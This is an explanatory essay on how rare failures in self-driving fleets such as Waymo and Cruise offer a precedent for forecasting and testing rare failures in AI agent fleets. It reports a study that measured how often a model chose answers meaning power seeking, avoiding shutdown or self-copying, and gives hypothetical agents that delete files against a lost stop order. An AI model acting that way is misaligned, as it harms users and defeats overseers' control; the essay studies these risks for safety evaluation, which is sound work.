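# Rare events in self-driving fleets as a precedent for AI agents

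## What is being compared when people liken AI agents to self-driving cars?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and interprets traffic. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an email account. People compare the two because both face situations that their makers cannot list in advance, and because companies release each as many copies of the same software. Driverless cars have a head start, having carried the public long enough and in large enough numbers that situations which are very rare on any one trip occur somewhere in the fleet every week. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's AI work, has cited their slow arrival to argue that dependable agents will be slow to arrive too. Agent developers might also borrow working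 methods developed for driverless cars.

A crash on May 8, 2026 shows the kind of situation at issue. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one of them signalled to a driverless taxi to stop. The car, operated by Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, stopped completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which draws on Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Then crossing traffic briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Nobody had withdrawn the order to stop, and a human driver normally keeps obeying an officer while a truck passes between them.

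An AI agent could fail in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, an office manager asks an agent to clear duplicate files out of a shared drive, then writes to it halfway through, "Don't delete anything more until I've spoken to the accountant." The agent stops deleting and goes on cataloguing. A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long task the software around it may condense older messages to make room. Here the condensed version keeps the list of duplicates but leaves out the manager's order, and the agent deletes the rest. As at the intersection, the instruction still applied after the evidence of it had dropped out of view.

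### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Many cars on sale can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, and some can follow a whole route through a town. If the person at the wheel has to watch the road and be ready to take over, this is driver assistance, however much of the steering the computer does. In driverless operation, the automated system does all the driving, and nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to step in. Waymo counts its experience in rider-only miles, which are miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, whether or not there is a passenger. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in California state data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives are without a passenger.

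The distinction between supervised and rider-only driving matters for AI agents because a person who watches every move also catches errors, so a good supervised record is little evidence of how the machine would perform alone. The same is true of a coding assistant that proposes each change and waits for approval. An agent that works overnight with access to live accounts is much closer to a robotaxi, so the relevant part of the driving record is the rider-only miles, driven without a human driver in the car.

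Driverless cars still depend on people, however. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver, since companies rely on remote staff who respond when a car requests help with an uncertain situation. The essay also gives a useful account of what makes a situation hard for a self-driving car.

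### What counts as an edge case

In engineering, an edge case is generally a problem that arises at some extreme of a system's operation. Among people who discuss driverless cars, the phrase has shifted towards meaning "rare" or "unusual", and Koopman complains that companies use it to dismiss embarrassing news stories. He defines an edge case as a situation that is under-represented in or missing from a system's training data, regardless of how odd it looks to people. Rain is an edge case for a car whose makers collected data only on sunny days, and an ice cream truck in winter is one if the winter data included none.

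Koopman illustrates the idea by drawing training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. The system should have no trouble with a new situation that falls inside a cluster. But some situations, such as a frozen or flooded road, fall far outside both, and the system has no basis for responding to them. Objects can be novel in the same way. At naval air stations, Koopman has come across stop signs that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Ordinary things can be novel too. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

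Other edge cases fall between two familiar conditions. After rain stops, a road may be damp but free of puddles, and a system with data only for dry and wet roads could arbitrarily treat it as one or the other. Such a case may be harder to notice than a flood because the scene resembles ones the system handles well.

The hardest rare events for a designer to anticipate are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example involves a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross, if they intend to, and then drive on. If instead a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes can look nearly alike, and each clue that distinguishes them can fail. The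 worker probably wears a high-visibility vest, but the construction zone may be out of sight round a corner. A detailed map may record the permanent sign, but maps have errors and some vehicles lack them in some places. Stop signs near schools raise a similar problem, because a crossing guard's paddle means stop when the guard extends it and nothing when it hangs at the guard's side.

The May crash fits this third description well. Officers, crossing traffic and blocked views are all common, and the problem lay in their order and timing. Agent versions are easy to construct, though these too are hypothetical. For example, "delete the old records" is an instruction when it comes from the agent's user, but only content when it appears in a document the user has asked the agent to summarise. As with the two stop signs, the right response depends on who is presenting the words.

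Mack Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a report for the car news site InsideEVs, argues that driving is a social behaviour as much as a matter of rules. He describes the rolling roadblock, in which a California patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. He had never heard of one when he moved to the state, and the first he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. A Waymo car that came up behind one tried to pass. Both he and the Waymo car faced an edge case by Koopman's definition, if it is stretched a little to cover people. Koopman thinks people cope better partly because they have a robust picture of how the world works, and partly because they can tell when something feels wrong and reduce the risk while they think.

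Koopman writes that, unless its equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, meaning something it had too little training on. He expects some readers to object, and they have a point. A system could learn the wrong lesson from plentiful examples, and if every error is an edge case, the term doesn't explain any of them. He answers that such objections are really about whether more training can fix a fault. It seems clearer to define edge cases by the situation, whether or not the car makes a mistake, since a car can handle an edge case well, for instance by stopping, and can also fail in a situation that is common in its training data.

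Under this definition, a customer has little way of telling which of the office's everyday routines are edge cases for an agent until it gets one wrong, because few people outside the developer know what the model's training data contains.

A company can usually fix a single missing situation. The difficulty is the long tail, the very large set of situations that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. Koopman compares it with learning about the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The sample would probably include no million-dollar prize, let alone the jackpot, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million, even though people win these prizes regularly and players care about them most. In the same way, a large sample of driving data can contain few or no severe crashes, even though those crashes matter most.

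### How large the driverless fleets are

Waymo is the largest source of evidence on driverless operation in the United States. Its public safety page reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. These five areas account for the whole total, so it excludes miles in newer markets such as San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where anyone can now hail a ride, as Waymo (2026) announced on October 14. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, or just under 4 million a week, and the figure for all cities together may well be higher.

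The number of vehicles has to come from safety filings. A recall here is a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA, and for software the remedy is usually an update. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging a Waymo recall in June, lists 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo filed two more recalls in November, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the entire fleet. The November count includes sixth-generation vehicles, so the difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of growth. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reported in March 2026 that Pony.ai and WeRide were selling rides outside the United States, that Tesla had started a service in Austin, and that Avride, Motional and Zoox planned paid services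 within the year.

Over this distance, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculated this itself from crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and the benchmark excludes freeways. But the average does not show which situations led to the remaining crashes. A fleet with roughly this record still had the collision at the intersection where traffic was being directed by hand.

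### The correspondences

The comparison between cars and agents depends on a handful of pairings, which the table sets out.

| Driving | AI agent | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Mile | Step (one action, such as a click or a command), or a whole task | Unit of exposure, the amount of operation over which one counts events |
| Vehicle | Instance (one running copy of an agent) | One of many copies of the same software |
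| Operational design domain (the stated roads, speeds, weather and places in which a vehicle should work) | Permitted tools, accounts and data | Limit on the situations that the system can meet |
| Disengagement (automated driving switches off, or a human test driver takes over) | A person interrupts, corrects or stops the agent | Sign of trouble short of an accident |
| Simulator | Test sandbox (an isolated computer environment, away from real accounts) | Place where a failure should do no harm |

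The closest match in the comparison is between a vehicle and an instance of an agent. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic followed a collision involving one car but covered all 4,488, because a flaw in shared software is present in every vehicle that runs it. Instances of an agent share a model in the same way. However, an operator can start a thousand more instances in an afternoon, which no car company can do with cars.

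The comparison between miles and agent steps is looser. Even in driving, the choice of unit affects what gets counted. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, but counting rides leaves out the miles driven without passengers, when a car is just as likely to meet a police officer at an intersection. An agent's step has no fixed size, since reading a file and sending a payment each count as one step.

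A self-driving car's operational design domain corresponds only partly to an agent's permitted tools. When Waymo withdrew its cars from all US freeways in November 2026, it removed a whole class of situations at once. An agent's operator can likewise take away a payment tool, but a browser is a single tool that can take the agent almost anywhere online.

All of these pairings are used to make the same claim, that a failure too rare to see in testing becomes routine at scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "the one in a million events we navigate on a weekly basis". This is consistent with Waymo's mileage, at which a once-in-a-million-miles event would come up about four times a week. In its September safety update, Waymo equated its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or at most 900,000 miles per lifetime, so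 a typical driver would meet such an event about once, if ever.

The claim carries over to agents only if their serious failures are rare enough to escape testing and the steps of separate instances add up as the miles of separate cars do. If agents fail often, ordinary testing will expose the problem, and rare failures are a lesser worry. If many instances meet the same unfamiliar situation at once, their failures will come together, and a weekly average will give little warning.

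## How does a rare event become routine in a fleet, and can testing reveal it first?

How often a fleet meets some event depends on the event's rate per mile and on the fleet's exposure in miles. Their product is the expected count:

expected count = rate × exposure

Waymo's fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week, so an event that occurs once in 10 million miles happens about every two and a half weeks on average.

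The expected count is an average over many weeks. To find the chance that the event happens at all in a given stretch of driving, suppose that every mile carries the same small probability p, whatever happened on the miles before. One mile passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and n miles in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly exp(−p × n), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The rest is the chance of meeting the event at least once:

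chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

The fleet has a 33% chance of encountering the once-in-10-million-mile event in one week of driving and an 80% chance in four. Over a year, in which the fleet drives about 208 million miles, the chance of not encountering it is about one in a billion. A single driver who covers 850,000 miles in a lifetime, which is close to what Waymo assumes in its own comparison with human lifetimes, has an expected count of 0.085 and an 8% chance of ever encountering the event.

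| How rare the event is | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week | Chance that one driver meets it in 850,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | About 4 a week | 57% |
| Once in 10 million miles | One every 2.5 weeks | 8% |
| Once in 100 million miles | One about every 6 months | 0.8% |
| Once in 1 billion miles | One about every 5 years | Under 0.1% |

Most engineers on the project will never have encountered the events in the lower rows of the table, so personal experience is a poor guide to what a fleet needs to handle. The formula assumes that events arrive independently. When they cluster, as in a flood, the gaps between clusters grow longer, so a few months without an event are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

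### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had an event of this kind early in its driverless service. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars accelerated toward the crosswalk on the far side. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent there. She stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking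 first, and its driver later fled.

The impact sent her into the path of the Cruise car. The software issued its braking command a quarter of a second before contact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

Cruise had designed its cars to either stay where they were after a collision or pull over out of traffic, depending on the type and severity of the impact. Here the software classified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at speeds of up to 7.7 mph. Her body was making one wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. Otherwise the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving.

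Accounts differ on how well the Cruise car tracked her. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Koopman, drawing on the same investigation, notes that the car lost track of the woman two seconds before reaching her and tracked her only intermittently after that. If it had braked the moment she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, it would not have hit her. The two accounts are consistent if Exponent's conclusion refers to the period before the Nissan struck her.

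Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often the fault could recur. On October 26, it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur "every 10 million - 100 million miles of driving on average", and paused its driverless fleet. The estimate appears in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 copies of the driving system. The remedy was a software update that, Cruise wrote, would have kept the car still on October 2.

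Cruise had driven up to 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024). The company's own estimate implies 0.05 to 0.5 such crashes over that distance, or a 5% to 39% chance of at least one. Cruise may have been somewhat unlucky, or its estimate may have been too optimistic, and one crash is not enough to tell which. The 95% confidence interval for one crash in 5 million miles runs from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with Waymo's present mileage would have such a crash every two and a half to 25 weeks on average.

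The estimate also depends on which other collisions count as the same event. Cruise described the trigger as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Koopman points out that the woman was at least partly on the hood before the car ran over her. Counting every collision that the software might misclassify would give a higher rate.

Some links in the chain were probably far more common than the crash itself. Cars meet people in crosswalks every day, and Koopman argues that accelerating towards one may breach California's road rules. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A more ordinary collision could also show that a car will drive off without consulting anyone. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking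 a pedestrian through an impact like this one. That is an understandable description of the whole sequence, but a test that checked the links separately could still have caught several of them.

On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the regulator's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, followed by 24% of the workforce. A single rare event started this damage, and Cruise's handling of regulators made it much worse.

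### Why fixing what turns up may not be enough

Cruise could write a fix once it had seen the fault, but how much such fixes help a fleet depends on how many other faults remain. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and its developer drives a billion test miles, enough to meet about 1,000 surprises.

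Suppose a developer's cars meet a surprise once every 1 million miles on average, so they meet about 1,000 in 1 billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and with luck fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the 1,000 surprises are nearly all different, and the developer has seen only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those perfectly lengthens the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

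The total is about 1,000 surprises in both cases, but a developer can tell them apart by how often the same problems recur. If the same few keep coming back, fixing them will help a great deal. If almost every problem is new, that suggests most of the risk is still undiscovered.

The second pattern is the long tail, which Koopman calls a heavy tail in the abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warned there that it could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working. He was careful about how far this describes real roads, and his slide includes a question mark with the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also assumes that each fix cures only the surprise that prompted it. A good fix may cover many related situations, which is presumably why Koopman recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual events. The developer still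 has to guess the classes correctly, and road testing alone does not reveal the ones left out.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

A developer could ignore the causes of a harm and measure only how often it occurs. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

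Call the rate of failure per mile F, so that the chance of completing one mile without a failure is R = 1 − F. The chance of completing n miles without a failure is R^n. If that chance is very small and the fleet has nevertheless had no failures, its true rate is probably lower than F. The confidence C in this conclusion is

C = 1 − R^n, which rearranges to n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With C at 95%, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. With F at 1.09 per 100 million, the bottom is about −0.0000000109. The answer is 275 million miles without a single death. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes three divided by the rate, which is the earlier formula for at least one event turned round. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

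This is a minimum, since it allows for no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it lies below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, over which the human rate would produce 96 deaths. Injury rates can be tested in fewer miles because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Roughly 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate.

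When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and 1.3 million test miles. They concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving before release, and their arithmetic still holds. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the project's successor, had come within about a week's driving of RAND's figure, but it did so by carrying the public. A company that needed this evidence before it could carry passengers could never have collected it.

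### What the crash record shows

Even at this mileage, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its miles too few to show a statistically significant difference. It combines deaths with serious injuries, and its rate for these crashes is 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for the human benchmark. That is about three crashes, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate.

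In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a useful outside check on Waymo's own figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It covers about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, and excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

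Most of the work was making the crash reports comparable with human crash data. At the time, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 records from all companies, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped cases that did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes or involved a person driving, along with two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. This left 736 incidents.

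For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. At least two had to agree; otherwise all three discussed the case. They kept 159 crashes, or 22%, including 79 marked only as "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

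This result depends heavily on the filtering. Without it, Waymo's 372 driverless incidents would come to about 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because it would count every light scrape involving a Waymo car and only the human crashes that reached the police. The gap would vanish only if the researchers had wrongly discarded about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out, which seems unlikely. They also checked their judgement against federal records, which showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they rejected.

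The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the preprint, or 4% higher according to IIHS's news release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes in little more than half a million miles, so the true rate there could plausibly be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate.

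Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo estimates 82% fewer, although the human rates they used are far apart, at 1.49 and 3.77 per million miles. Waymo adjusts its human rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The similar results are reassuring, but they are not independent, because both rely on crashes that Waymo reported and miles that Waymo published. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

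Part of the gap in injuries arises because nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag goes off, whether or not anyone is aboard, are also 82% rarer than its benchmark. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not by itself make a service safe.

The study found no deaths in crashes involving driverless cars. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

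None of these totals would reveal a fault like Cruise's either. Waymo's injury rate corresponds to about 180 crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fault that injured somebody once in 100 million miles would add about three, and chance alone moves the total by more than that. To find the fault, someone would have to read the individual reports and recognise that those three crashes had the same cause.

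### When the software changes

The formulas treat the fleet's miles as repeated trials of one system, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo combines crashes from all releases, reasoning that splitting them would leave too little data for each. It also notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast.

A hypothetical company drives 4 million miles a week and releases new software every six weeks, so each version accumulates 24 million miles. If a version has no crashes of a certain kind in that distance, the rule of three supports only the claim that such a crash occurs less than once in 8 million miles. If successive versions together drove 270 million miles without such a crash, the combined record would support a claim of less than once in 90 million miles, but only if every version carried the same risk.

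The relevance of miles driven on earlier software depends on what has changed since. Each version inherits most of its code and much of its behaviour, including faults, from the one before. Cruise's recall covered software produced over two full years, so the fault in its collision response apparently persisted across releases. Miles driven on earlier versions were therefore relevant to that fault, but they would not have helped reveal one introduced in the latest update.

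The running total is better evidence about the developer than about the car now on the road. It shows that Waymo's way of building and approving software has produced good results so far, which gives some reason to expect the next release to be good too. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release. Past results are likely to be even weaker evidence for agents, because a developer may replace the whole underlying model, and a year of clean logs from the old model may have little bearing on how the new one behaves.

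### Steps, tasks and fleets of agents

For an agent, exposure builds up within a single task as well as across a fleet. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the task, then a 200-step task succeeds with probability 0.999^200, or about 82%, so nearly one in five such tasks fails.

| Chance that a step goes right | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
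|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% | Practically 0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Both assumptions are crude. An agent can often notice a failed command and try again, and if it repairs nine errors in ten, the 200-step task succeeds 98% of the time. Errors also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer tasks. Errors in some steps, such as sending a payment, cannot be repaired, and an average over all steps doesn't show how often these more serious errors occur.

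A few dozen test runs will expose a failure that spoils one task in five, but a much rarer failure can escape testing and still happen regularly across a fleet. Suppose a software company runs 10,000 instances of an agent, each completing ten tasks of 200 steps a day, for a total of 20 million steps a day. If an instance deletes a folder that other people are still using once in every 50 million steps, this will happen about every two and a half days. Had the company tested the agent on 1,000 tasks before release, or 200,000 steps, it would have had a 0.4% chance of seeing the deletion. For a 95% chance, it would have needed 150 million steps, or 750,000 test tasks, which is about as many as its customers run in the first week after launch.

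### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations record each trial as a failure or a success, so a developer who has seen no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. A tester can learn more about a language model by sending it exactly the same input a hundred times and counting how often it misbehaves. This can show that one input is much more likely to cause trouble than another, even if neither usually does. Car companies can't do this on real roads because they can't recreate an intersection and its crowd exactly.

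*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, presents a forecasting method based on this idea. The researchers start with a sample of queries, the inputs that users send, and a behaviour that a program can recognise in the output. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one response shows the behaviour. They either calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular text or sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour. Most queries have a very low elicitation probability, and the danger at scale comes mainly from the few with the highest.

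The next step is to work out how the highest score grows as more queries arrive. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Far enough into the tail, a graph of the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it should be close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

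Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth worst, which marks the top hundredth of the sample, has 0.1%. The value of −ln p is 6.9 for the tenth worst and 4.6 for the worst, so it falls by a third from the one-in-a-hundred query to the one-in-a-thousand query. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The developer can make these forecasts without having seen a query with an elicitation probability above 1%.

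The last step turns the line into a forecast of risk. If each of n queries receives one response, the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

with p₁ to pₙ drawn from the measured scores for ordinary queries and from the extended line for extreme ones. It is the same calculation as for the miles of a fleet, except that the rate varies from query to query. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single query is likely to cause trouble.

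They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

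A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

The experiment closest to a fleet of agents used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions companies use to adapt a model to jobs such as sales or medical advice. The researchers asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how likely the worst prompt would make that answer. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a forecast based on the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no prompt in the sample made the bad answer the more likely one,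 and on those the errors were 14 and 18 points. The researchers acknowledge that the questions were short and artificial, and a model's answers may differ from what it does with real tools.

Like the road calculations, the method requires test queries to come from the same distribution as queries after release, so that the forecast covers only a change in number. The study did not examine what happens when the distributions differ. They can differ because people who want to misuse a model adapt to its refusals, and ordinary users bring it new kinds of work once they find out what it can do. The study also never forecast beyond 1,000 times its sample size, because checking the answer at millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. Ten scores are few for fitting a line, and a sample may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.

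For an agent, the natural approach is to treat a whole task as the query and run it many times. If the agent sends a document to the wrong person in 3 runs out of 500, the estimated elicitation probability for that task is 0.6%. This takes far more compute than sampling short replies, since each run may take hundreds of steps. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising queries early, which would reduce the compute needed. They also suggest importance sampling, which deliberately draws more of the rare bad outcomes and corrects for it afterwards.

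The forecast also requires someone to name the behaviour before it can be scored, so it works for rare instances of a known kind of failure, such as a leaked password or a deleted folder. Cruise's engineers would have needed to think of a car driving off with a person underneath before they could use a similar method. The forecast would also miss a failure that depends on a combination missing from every test task, because every task in the sample would score zero and there would be no line to extend. To account for changes in what users ask, Jones and colleagues recommend building the test sample from past usage or a small trial release, and repeating the measurement while the system is in service.

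## How do driving companies find rare situations in their records, and can agent logs be searched the same way?

Driving companies look for rare situations by scenario mining, which means searching driving records for rare or informative moments to use in training and testing. Cars record what their sensors detect, and a trigger, a rule that marks a moment as worth keeping, picks out a clip. Engineers then search the archive for similar clips, since a system learns little from one example. People or large computer models label each clip, for instance by marking which shape is a person and what the car should have done. Some clips go into the training data. Others go into a regression test set, a fixed collection of past problems that each new version must pass before release. Engineers have to keep the two sets separate, or the test will only measure whether the system has memorised its training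 data. The company then installs the new version on its cars, and the process repeats.

### Triggers and what they miss

Tesla gave an unusually concrete account of its triggers in 2021. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the company was running 221 hand-written triggers on a fleet of about a million customer cars. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reported that some fired when two cameras disagreed about an object, or when a camera disagreed with the radar. Tesla also targeted situations likely to need special care, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. New software ran in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling the car, and Tesla logged its mistakes. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, the resulting collection held about 1 million ten-second clips, or roughly 2,800 hours of driving.

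The simplest trigger is a human takeover. If a test driver grabs the wheel, something probably went wrong, and the trigger works even if nobody knows what it was. But it misses mistakes that the driver did not notice, and it cannot work in rider-only cars, which have no driver.

Searching for disagreement between sensors or models doesn't require a driver, but it misses errors that they share. In the May 2026 crash, crossing traffic hid the police officer. A truck that hides an officer from a camera will usually hide him from a laser sensor too, so the search will find no disagreement between them about whether he is there.

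A third trigger compares the system's forecasts with what happened a few seconds later. It needs no labels, because the recording shows the outcome. Cruise's software predicted that the woman in the crosswalk would be out of the car's lane in time, and a search for people who stayed in a crosswalk longer than predicted could have turned up many harmless cases of the same mistake. Such a search misses dangerous situations that unfold as forecast. Its results also depend on the model, since one version may get a clip wrong that the next forecasts correctly.

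Finally, an engineer can type a description of what to look for. Early mining methods relied on hand-written rules, according to *SMc2f* (2026), while recent ones use language models. Intel, then the parent company of the driving-technology firm Mobileye, claimed in 2022 that Mobileye could search 200 petabytes of recordings with text queries and get thousands of results within seconds. This method is limited because someone has to think of the query.

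### What Waymo's filter kept

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo filtered its driving logs to build a public dataset of 4,021 clips of rare situations. Software had already labelled the logs with the position and likely path of each object. The researchers combined hand-written rules applied to these labels with language models that can interpret images, and sorted the clips into 11 categories, including construction zones, debris and special vehicles.

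In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People reviewed those miles and kept 30% of them, or about one in every 3,000 of the original miles. They rejected the other 70% as false alarms. To find out how many rare situations the filter missed, people would have to review a random sample of the 6.38 million discarded miles.

Rare clips are also hard to label, because the recorded driver's response is only one of several good ones. When a scooter falls in front of a car, driving partly off the road may be sensible, though an ordinary scoring rule would penalise it. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and score a system by how closely its path matches those the experts preferred.

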